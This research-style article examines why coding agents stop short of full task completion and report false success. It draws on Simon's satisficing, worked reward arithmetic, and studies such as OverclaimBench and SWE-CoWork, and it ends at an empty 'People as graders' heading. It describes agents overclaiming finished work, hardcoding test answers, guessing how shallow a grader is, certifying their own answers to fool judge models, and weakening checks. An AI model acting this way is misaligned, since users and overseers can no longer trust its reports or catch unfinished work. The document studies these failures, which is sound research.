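# Satisficing versus full task completion in learned agents

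## What satisficing means and what counts as finishing a task

Satisficing is choosing an option because it is good enough, without seeking the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people decide when they lack the information or computing power to find the best option. In 2026 the term appeared in research on coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code to complete software tasks. These agents often hand over work that looks finished but isn't. Researchers disagree about why, and Simon's term may not fit what the agents do. The cause matters because a remedy for an agent that has lost track of the work may do nothing for one that has learned to look successful.

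### Simon's idea

The standard model of choice in economics assumed that a decision-maker knows every available option, works out the consequences of each, and picks the one with the highest value. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence of people performing such computations in situations of any complexity. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player from the middle of a game allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations. Simon found that he could cut the lines of play worth examining to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly won position rather than the best possible move.

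Simon replaced the full comparison of options with a search and a threshold. For example, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is high enough. The seller may never see offers of $16,000 and $25,000 side by side, and may have to accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer is coming. This was one of Simon's replies to the possible objection that a rational seller would prefer the $25,000.

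Simon called the threshold the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. A maximiser compares all the options and picks the option a with the largest value V(a). A satisficer takes the first option it finds for which V(a) ≥ k, where k is the aspiration level, and stops searching. When several things matter, each has its own aspiration level, and an acceptable option has to reach all of them.

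The level a decision-maker accepts as good enough changes with experience. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon noted that a decision-maker can also respond to a fruitless search by keeping the level where it is and looking at more options. He suggested that more persistent decision-makers rely more on widening the search and less on lowering the level.

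The 1955 article did not name this procedure. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the word to Simon's 1956 follow-up article. The word is apparently a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", although Garg (2018), in *satisfice*, dates an older use, as a synonym of "satisfy", to 1561.

Satisficing also differs from stopping when further search is likely to cost more than it brings in. A person who stops for that reason is still maximising, but counts the cost of search. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) pointed out that people facing a complicated decision usually lack the estimates of search costs and returns that this calculation requires. An aspiration level removes the need for those estimates.

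Satisficing does not necessarily produce poor work. Artinger and colleagues conclude that it typically does worse than optimising when the decision-maker knows all the options and their probabilities, but can do better when nobody can know them. Whether a satisficer finishes a task depends on its aspiration level, and it will finish if that level is "every requirement met".

The word "satisficing" also may not fit machines that quit early. Simon (1996) wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that the satisficer accepts good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". A coding agent that stops with most of its time and budget unspent seems to have a choice.

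### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, often called a harness, that lets the model use tools to open, search and edit files, and to run commands. The harness sends the user's task to the model, which produces text that may include a request to use a tool. If it does, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's own coding agent repeats this cycle until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

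The loop itself contains no test of whether the task is done. Anthropic's *Agent loop* lists an option for developers to limit what a run may cost. Unless a run reaches a limit like that, it ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool request. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of the coding agent Claude Code, gives the stopping criterion for an ordinary request as "Claude judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* names verifying results as one of three phases, after gathering context and taking action, but the model decides which checks to run and whether the results are good enough.

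Stopping is therefore an output of the model, and training shapes it like any other output. The closing message both ends the run and tells the user what happened. The transcript, which is the full record of reasoning, actions and tool results, may run to hundreds of steps, and many users will read only the closing message.

Much of the relevant training is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model many tasks, let it attempt each one, usually several times, and score the attempts with a grader, which can be a test suite, another model, or a person. The score is a number called the reward, R. In a simple set-up, R is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. To raise the expected value of R, the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the actions in high-reward runs become more likely and those in low-reward runs less likely. These actions include writing the closing message, so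 if runs that end at a certain point keep earning a reward of 1, the model becomes more likely to end there.

The grader is a proxy for what the developers want, and rarely a perfect one. Simon described something similar in human organisations, where people who cannot connect a broad goal to particular actions judge their decisions against a subordinate goal that they can connect. In his Nobel lecture, he gave the example of two Milwaukee officials in the 1930s who agreed on the aims of the city's recreation programme but kept quarrelling over its budget, because one thought of a playground as a physical facility and the other as a place for supervised play. A test suite is much the same kind of subordinate goal, since it is easy to measure and somebody had to choose what went into it.

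### A task with 40 places

An invented example shows how much of a task tests can leave unchecked. A shop's codebase displays prices with an old function that assumes every amount is in dollars. A developer has written a new function that also takes a currency, and asks a coding agent to replace the old function with it in all 40 places, passing each customer's own currency. The agent can see and run tests that cover 12 of those places, but nothing it can run covers the other 28. It has permission to edit every file, and ample time.

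Full completion means meeting every requirement the task states, whether or not the grader checks it. In this example, the agent must make 40 conversions, each with the right currency. It does not have to make improvements the developer never asked for, so it can leave ugly code next to a converted line and still complete the task.

Suppose a training task looks like this one, and the grader consists only of the 12 tests. A run that converts just the 12 tested places earns a reward of 1, the same as a run that converts all 40, so the reward does not favour finishing the job. This also makes it hard to say whether an agent that stops at 12 is satisficing. It has done less than the whole job the developer had in mind, but it has earned the maximum reward. The agent could be a satisficer with a low aspiration level, or it could be thoroughly maximising a poorly designed score.

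### Four ways of falling short

Early stopping is ending the work while stated requirements are unmet and the agent still has the time and means to continue. In the example, the agent converts the 12 tested places, sees the tests pass, and writes its closing message with 28 places untouched. The condition about time and means excludes agents that ran out of either, so experimenters have to make sure agents have enough of both. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files. They made sure each collection fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every model they tested, so that lack of space could not explain an unopened file.

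An agent can also visit all 40 places but weaken the requirement, doing something easier than the task asked for. For example, it might note in its reasoning that it should look up the currency in each customer's account, then pass dollars everywhere. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) study a strict form of this, which they call specification satisficing. It has three conditions: the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement, commits to a different one that does not, and accepts the latter for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

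Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types, all of which are easy to imagine in the shop's code:

- The agent reinterprets the requirement, and takes "each customer's own currency" to mean the currency in which the shop does business.
- It narrows the scope, on the assumption that foreign customers will never reach these pages.
- It lowers the standard, and treats dollars as good enough for now.
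- It perceives a conflict. If the developer had also asked for fast pages, the agent might decide that looking up currencies would slow them down, and drop the lookup.

This definition applies only if the agent considered the right choice. An agent that never thought of looking up the currency has made an ordinary mistake. The final code would be identical in both cases, so evidence for specification satisficing has to come from the agent's reasoning or from what it reports when asked.

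In a workaround, the agent directs its effort at the check and leaves the work undone. For example, it could leave the old function in all 40 places and pass all 12 tests by adding a few lines that recognise the test inputs and return the expected text. When the check is the grader, this is reward hacking, which means scoring high by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Wang and Zhang separate reward hacking from specification satisficing by what the agent can observe. The agent can see a test result and act on it directly, but it has no such signal for whether its reading of a requirement is correct. The boundary is probably less clean in practice, since an agent might accept a weaker reading partly because the visible tests will pass under it.

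An agent overclaims when its closing message reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, as when it converts 12 places and writes that all 40 now use the new function. Smyth and colleagues chose this definition because it requires no guess about intent and does not depend on the quality of the work. An agent can therefore overclaim about a finished job, for instance by converting all 40 places correctly and then reporting a final test run that never took place. An agent that converts 12 places and writes only that it has "updated the price display" has not overclaimed, because the statement is not false, though most readers would get the wrong idea. Smyth and colleagues count failing to mention unfinished work separately, as omission, and use "misleading" for omission and overclaiming together.

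These failures can occur in the same run. Early stopping and overclaiming naturally go together, because an agent that stops at 12 has to write a closing message and may claim in it that the task is complete.

### Sandbagging and honest failure

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, typically meant to make testers underrate a system's abilities. A sandbagging agent would convert 12 places to seem incapable of converting 40. Overclaiming and workarounds, unlike sandbagging, make the work look better than it is. Early stopping is harder to distinguish from sandbagging because both could produce the same code. Telling them apart requires evidence of the agent's purpose, such as its reasoning or a change in performance once it has nothing to gain from a low score.

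An honest failure also leaves the task incomplete, but the agent has tried, met an obstacle it could not get past, and reported it. Suppose nine of the 40 places were in a folder the agent had no permission to edit. If it converted the other 31 and listed the nine in its closing message, the developer would have an unfinished job and an accurate account of it. An agent that stops at 12 for no visible reason and admits that 28 remain is a mixed case, because its report is true but it still stopped early. Smyth and colleagues would class the disclosed gap as an admission.

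### Four explanations

Suppose, finally, that the agent converts the 12 tested places, stops, and reports the whole job as done. The transcript will show that this happened without necessarily showing why. There are four explanations to compare:

- The agent aims at apparent success, because training has rewarded whatever makes work look finished to the grader, and 12 passing tests with a confident message are enough for that.
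- The agent stops because more effort has stopped paying, with each further conversion costing time and steps and adding little or nothing to the reward that training has led it to pursue.
- The agent has accepted a weaker reading of the task, such as "convert the calls that the tests cover", and has met the requirement as it now reads it.
- The agent cannot tell that work is missing, because it never found the other 28 places or lost track of them along the way, and its closing message is a mistake.

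## How often coding agents stop short and what they report

All four explanations start from the observation that coding agents leave work undone and report it as finished. Published rates of this behavior range from about 2% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted, so the rates are hard to interpret without the definitions behind them.

### Reviews with unopened files

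The highest rate comes from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks built by Smyth and colleagues. File review is convenient to study because the transcript shows which files the agent opened. Three of the five scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs or writes a planning brief from 519 documents in a software team's backlog. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response disabled.

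A program checks the transcript and counts a file as touched if a tool result showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. This is a generous measure, though seeing the filename alone doesn't count. When a run has missed at least one file, a judge model compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files, then labels the run an admission, an omission or an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on every incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

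Each of the twelve models attempted every scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Claude Fable 5 did best, but touched every file in only 47 of its 100 runs. In every run, the agent stopped without being forced to.

It is less certain that they failed the task. Each scenario asks for a short brief, and a human reviewer might reasonably search a billing service for its risky parts instead of reading all of it. Smyth and colleagues consider selective reading legitimate if the agent discloses it. The 67.9% is therefore weaker evidence of early stopping than it first appears. But the one-line rule also misses some shallow work, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

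### Undisclosed gaps

Agents gave misleading reports in 80.4% of the 774 incomplete runs, claiming complete coverage in 52.8% and leaving out the gap in 27.5%. They admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left out the gap in 65.9%.

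In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof out of 240 and reported that it had read them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and described its review as "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it skipped. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and 85 of the files had never appeared in its tool results. In a more candid report, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called most of the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

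The labels don't depend on an agent's motive, so they can't be used to infer it. An agent that opened 175 of 221 files may have lost count, but that is harder to believe of an agent that opened one of 240 proofs. A model might also write a stock sentence about thoroughness without having kept any count. Agents that had read under a tenth of the material were about as likely to claim full coverage as agents that had read almost everything, so slips at the end of long jobs can't fully explain the false claims.

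Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Unread lines probably account for most of this difference, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but readers of their reports knew that the review was partial. This higher miss rate is probably due in part to the many proof reviews in this group, where the defects were hard to spot.

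In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the job. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, possibly because the main agent did not know which files its subagents had skipped. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 out of 600.

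### Reports in ordinary use

Two other studies examined real work using SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

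- Overstated task success (69.3%): the agent announces a result that its work has not established.
- Misreported observations (13.3%): the agent gets a count, an action or the outcome of a check wrong. One agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%): the agent presents a guess about a cause as established, or states a false rule about how a tool behaves.
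- Misattributed evidence (8.3%): the agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong thing. One reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check that named an older version.

Overstated success is common partly because the agent does not have to invent anything. It has usually done some real work, and then claims a wider result than it achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A third raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, although the search page was still requesting 100 results.

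Yang and colleagues' method of collecting cases may also inflate the category. They included a claim only if a user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it. Users tend to notice when a feature they asked for doesn't work, but may never notice a wrong explanation of why something broke. The 69.3% may therefore differ from the share among all false claims.

Resolving one of these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes, counting the agent's responses and tool use but not the time users spent reading and thinking. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions.

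To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports, regardless of whether anyone had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them, and 100 of the reports had two or more.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. It started from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's description of agents creating a false impression of success. A judge model read each transcript and looked for "overselling", Transluce's term for cases where the agent's messages alone would give a user too favourable a picture of the work, even though the agent had the information to describe it accurately.

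The judge also marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, a broken planning tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up a choice for each and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not have seen it. For every case marked severe, a second model made the best argument it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether the verdict should stand.

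Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review or check without permission, in 1.9%. The summary that about 2% of sessions contain serious misbehaviour is based on these figures. Counting milder cases, Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own sessions.

Neither study measured how often agents stopped early. Transluce considered measuring laziness but decided against it, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent failed to do something it should have done. Its researchers found agents that could easily have checked their claims further, or that seemed to avoid a task, but did not count them.

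### Why the rates differ

| Source | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews, counting those that were incomplete and misleading | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-chat work reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
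| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions with any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

The highest figure excludes runs in which the agent touched all the files. With those runs included, 622 of 1,140 reviews (54.6%) were both incomplete and misleading. The lowest figure, 1.8%, counts only misleading statements that were flagrant or seriously harmful. An agent that falsely reported reading 221 files might well not meet that standard if nobody had acted on its report.

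Ignoring severity, the two SWE-chat studies found similar rates, 37.2% and 34.7%. The similarity is reassuring but not exact confirmation, because one study counted single reports and the other whole sessions, and both drew on the same pool of developers, who publish their code and chose to log their sessions.

The remaining gap between the SWE-chat figures and OverclaimBench probably comes from the tasks. Smyth and colleagues made their collections large and spread the evidence across connected files, partly because smaller and simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all agent work. Requests in ordinary use may be small enough that finishing them takes little more effort than claiming to have finished. The models also differed, since most of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which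 is older than any of the Claude models in OverclaimBench.

Coding agents probably don't misreport their work at a single rate, because the rate varies with the kind of use even when the definition stays the same. Transluce applied the same judge and criteria to SWE-chat sessions and to sessions from its own work, and found overselling about six times as often in SWE-chat. The cause could be the models, the tasks or the habits of the people giving instructions.

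### Passing tests without finishing

Tests are another way to detect unfinished work, since they check the code rather than the agent's report, but they can be too easy to pass. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared automatic scoring with human review. It gave an agent real software tasks and scored the code with human-written tests. Reviewers then examined 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The agent had often got the core function right, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

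METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each agent submission. Submissions that had passed all the tests would still need 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developer had taken to do the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough. They also include fixes both for requirements the task stated and for standards it never mentioned, and only missing the stated requirements counts against full completion.

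*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests newer models more strictly. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent gets a brief handoff and has to find out the rest by questioning colleagues. The handoff averages a little over 200 words, and the important requirements are spread across six colleagues on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The agent also has to settle contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. Private tests then check the result.

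The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that the original code failed and the finished code should pass, but they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 finished seven assignments and GPT-6 Astra finished eight.

Some of that gap follows from arithmetic. If an assignment had six requirements and an agent met each one independently with a probability of 0.63, it would meet all six only about 6% of the time (0.63^6 ≈ 0.06). A low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent tends to settle for less, since an agent could try equally hard on every requirement and still complete few assignments.

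But another of Xuan's results doesn't fit independent errors. Giving agents the complete requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, but left the share of completed assignments unchanged. If errors were independent, a rise from 0.63 to 0.79 in the six-requirement example would take the completion rate from about 6% to about 24%. It seems more likely that most assignments contained at least one part the agents kept getting wrong or leaving out, even when they had the complete requirements. The unchanged completion rate also means that missing information cannot explain most of the unfinished assignments.

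Other benchmarks show a similar gap. Faisal's *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (2026) reports that agents building payment integrations for Stripe scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. In *WideSWE* (2026), where one feature or fix requires changes in several codebases, the best set-up succeeded on 42.5% of 120 tasks. Some agents missed necessary changes, and others recognised remaining work but left it unfinished. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that success also drops when each request builds on the last.

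The strongest models do finish some long jobs. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulated nine-hour office workdays and counted a day as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. A model can therefore score well above zero under a strict all-or-nothing standard. The top score is higher than SWE-CoWork's, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not show that agents have improved since November.

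In SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. This resembles the overclaiming in OverclaimBench, where an agent that reports reading a file it never opened contradicts its own transcript. But agents in SWE-CoWork couldn't see the private tests, so an agent that reported a working feature may have written the code, tried it and believed it worked. The 31% will include such honest mistakes, and the test results alone can't separate them from claims the agent had reason to doubt.

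In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked success and honesty separately. They asked coding agents to build other agents, gave them a few example cases to develop against, and scored the finished products on cases the coding agents had not seen. In 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases by the end of development, but those 11 products averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases.

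A builder's report can be accurate despite a wide gap like this, because the product may work on every case the builder was able to try. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the final reports with the builders' own records. Of 42 reports on agents built from scratch, six claimed completion that the records contradicted, as did three of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. Together these are about 15% of the reports, far below the rate at which the products fell short. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

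## The view that agents aim to look successful

When an agent leaves work unfinished but confidently reports success, one explanation is that training produced both behaviors. Developers can reward only what a grader detects. If the grader mistakes unfinished work for finished work, the agent earns the full reward either way, and stopping short is usually easier. Such an agent would learn to make its work look finished, and would finish it only when the grader would otherwise catch the difference.

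Ryan Greenblatt set out this view in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". His evidence comes mostly from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Transluce started from his description of such agents.

### What Greenblatt saw

On large tasks with vague specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. Its final messages tended to list at length what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and to omit or play down what it hadn't. When Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning the omissions, even though he had told it to be thorough.

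In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote a plan that covered the conversion and the testing. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but left the program calling the old ones, added no interruptions and tested none of the new code. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the agent described keeping the old functions as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest.

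This closely resembles the shop example. There is a new function and the tests pass, but the program still mostly runs on the old code.

Greenblatt noticed that agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially parts that nobody could check at a glance, which suggests more than carelessness. Their mistakes also erred toward looking successful, and he almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw error messages showing that it had failed, and told him the task was done. Agents were also reluctant to test a whole program from end to end, even when asked, and preferred narrow tests that they could be confident of passing.

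When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, so it had the information to report accurately. This counts somewhat against the idea that the agent could not tell work was missing, but the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time. Greenblatt is unsure how available the knowledge was before he asked.

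Some of the agents' excuses are harder to explain as oversights. When a second agent reviewing the work pointed out a missing part, the first often called it future work or a documented limitation, or cited time constraints that did not exist.

Opus 4.6 left large gaps less often. Greenblatt attributes this mainly to its larger context window, because the problem usually began after an agent had done a lot of work. But he saw Opus 4.6 cheat outright far more often, in well over half of its attempts on some kinds of task. He switched to harder tasks around the time the model came out, so he can't say how much of the change was due to the model.

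These are the impressions of one person doing unusual work. Greenblatt often gives agents very hard jobs whose results are difficult to check, and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary software, which fits the low rate of severe overselling that Transluce found in everyday sessions. He also concedes that in many of his cases he can't fully tell whether the agent lacked ability or effort.

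### Why training might favour stopping at 12

Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He tentatively guesses that runs scored better when the agent silently skipped a part that might have failed visibly than when it tried that part and failed. He infers this from the agents' behavior, not from records of their training. People had also told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less than Anthropic's models but was less competent at loosely specified tasks, which slightly supports his guess. He suggests that both differences could arise if Anthropic had trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks.

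The 40-place example shows how such a preference could arise without anyone intending it. Once the 12 tests pass, the reward is at its maximum of 1, so the 28 untested conversions can't raise it.

The extra conversions can, however, lower the expected reward by breaking code that the tests cover. For example, an edit to an untested page might change a helper function that a tested page also uses. Suppose each of the 28 extra conversions has an independent 0.5% chance of breaking a visible test in a way that the agent fails to repair. The chance that all the tests still pass is then 0.995^28, or about 0.87, so finishing the job lowers the expected reward from 1 to about 0.87.

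Training turns this difference into a change in behaviour. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent converts all 40 places, with the agent stopping at 12 in the others. The average reward is

J(p) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.87 = 1 − 0.13p,

which is highest when p is 0. A common training method compares each attempt with the average of several at the same task. If half the runs finish and half stop, the average is about 0.93. Runs that stop at 12 score above it, so stopping there becomes more likely, while finishing runs score below it as a group and become less likely. The next round of training then starts with a smaller p.

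The 0.5% figure is invented, and an agent that carefully reruns the tests after each edit might bring the risk close to zero. If the risk were zero, J(p) would equal 1 for every p and the grader would reward both behaviours equally. Any other pressure, such as a small penalty for long runs, would then determine which one the agent learns. This grader gives the agent no reason to finish the task, whether the risk is 0.5% or zero.

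The argument would fail if graders checked the whole job often enough. Suppose that in a share q of similar training tasks, hidden tests cover all 40 places and an unfinished job scores 0. An agent that always stops at 12 averages 1 − q, while one that always finishes averages about 0.87, so finishing scores higher once q exceeds about 13%. Developers would need to check only some tasks in full, provided the agent could not tell which ones.

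An agent that could tell which tasks will be fully checked would earn more reward than one that always stops early or one that always finishes. If 20% of tasks are fully checked, always stopping early earns an average of 0.80 and always finishing earns 0.87, but finishing only the fully checked tasks earns about 0.97. When graders vary in how thoroughly they check, training therefore rewards an agent for guessing how thorough its grader will be.

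### Agents that guess at a shallow grader

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (2026), Yuqian Fu reports seeing this kind of guess while training and evaluating coding agents. The agent would reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of its own, make them pass, and declare the task done. It left unusual inputs untested and the real requirement unmet. On office tasks, agents guessed at the user's rough expectations and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met them.

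Fu first thought of this as reward hacking, then decided it was something different. The agent did only as much as it believed the grader required. This is a case of reward-seeking, meaning behaviour that depends on what the agent believes the grader rewards. The agent exploited no loophole, such as rewriting the tests so that they always passed, hardcoding the expected outputs or tampering with the scoring. Monitors that look for cheating would miss this behaviour, because every step looks legitimate.

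Fu gives an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind experiment in which an agent wrote tests before writing the code to be tested. The agent learned to write tests that were correct but nearly worthless, such as one checking that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list. It then wrote a function that always returned an empty list, which passed the test but was useless for any other input.

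In the shop's code, an agent like this might write a test that converts one price in dollars, see it pass and stop. An agent could also do this because it has poor judgement about testing, without considering any grader. In Fu's cases, the written reasoning suggests that the agent was guessing about the grader.

It is less clear how much unfinished work starts with such a guess. Fu attributes these guesses to evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a likely test. OpenAI trained a model by reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training, and measured how often its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests, which coding tasks resemble much more closely. Fu also cites OpenAI's estimates that GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of representative conversations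 with users, and GPT-5.1 in about 4%.

These rates look too low for openly stated suspicion to explain most unfinished work. An agent might have such beliefs without writing them down, and Fu notes that Anthropic has reported this kind of unspoken tracking in Claude Fable 5. An agent can also guess at someone's standards without suspecting that it is being tested, since ordinary users judge its work too. But an agent that has learned to stop once a test passes would behave in much the same way without guessing at anyone's standards.

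### Graders that read the report

The 12 tests do not check the agent's closing message, so a reward based only on them can explain why an agent stops early but not why it then claims to have finished. Explaining the claim requires a grader that reads it, such as another model or a person.

Developers often use a model as the judge when no test can settle whether work is good. They give it a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and it decides whether the work meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the judge's score as

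score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias term covers everything other than quality that sways the judge, including length, flattery and "self-certification", where the work includes claims about how good it is. Training raises the score, but it can do this by increasing the bias instead of the quality.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model came to certify most of its own answers. The model first learned to imitate answers to science questions that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with a model as judge. After 600 steps, simple phrase matching flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length. One answer was supposed to derive a formula from statistical physics. It stated that the derivation was present,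 that the text was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

Wang and colleagues then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for unsupported claims. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its original score had come from statements about the answers rather than their content.

A second model, trained with the same kind of judge and rubrics, rarely did this. Phrase matching flagged 1.7% of its answers, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Unlike the first model, it had started by writing its own answers while a larger model that could see the rubric guided its choice of words. So training with an easily fooled judge does not always produce empty claims. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, and the first model had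 probably learned to talk about the rubric from the answers it imitated.

Judges also give credit for partial work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the judge. At regular intervals, they asked a panel of three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

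About a third of the wrongly credited criteria asked for two things when the answer supplied only one. In about 18%, the judge inferred a point that the answer never made. Only about 3% involved a list with too few items, which is the closest match to 12 conversions out of 40. A judge that miscounts is therefore probably less of a problem than one that accepts half of a compound requirement.

A better judge also can't make up for a bad rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that a response can violate an essential requirement without penalty if the rubric omits it, as with the 28 untested places. In one comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the answers from before training. After training, the answers were more complete by the rubric's standards but less accurate and less relevant.

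These experiments used single written answers, and nobody has shown that the closing messages of coding agents come from the same process. But the same incentive arises easily in the shop example. Suppose a judge gives 0.3 for an honest report of 12 conversions, 1 for a false report of 40 that it accepts, and 0 for a false report that it catches. A false report scores higher on average unless the judge catches at least 70% of false reports. A judge that read the message without opening the files would catch almost none.

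### People as graders

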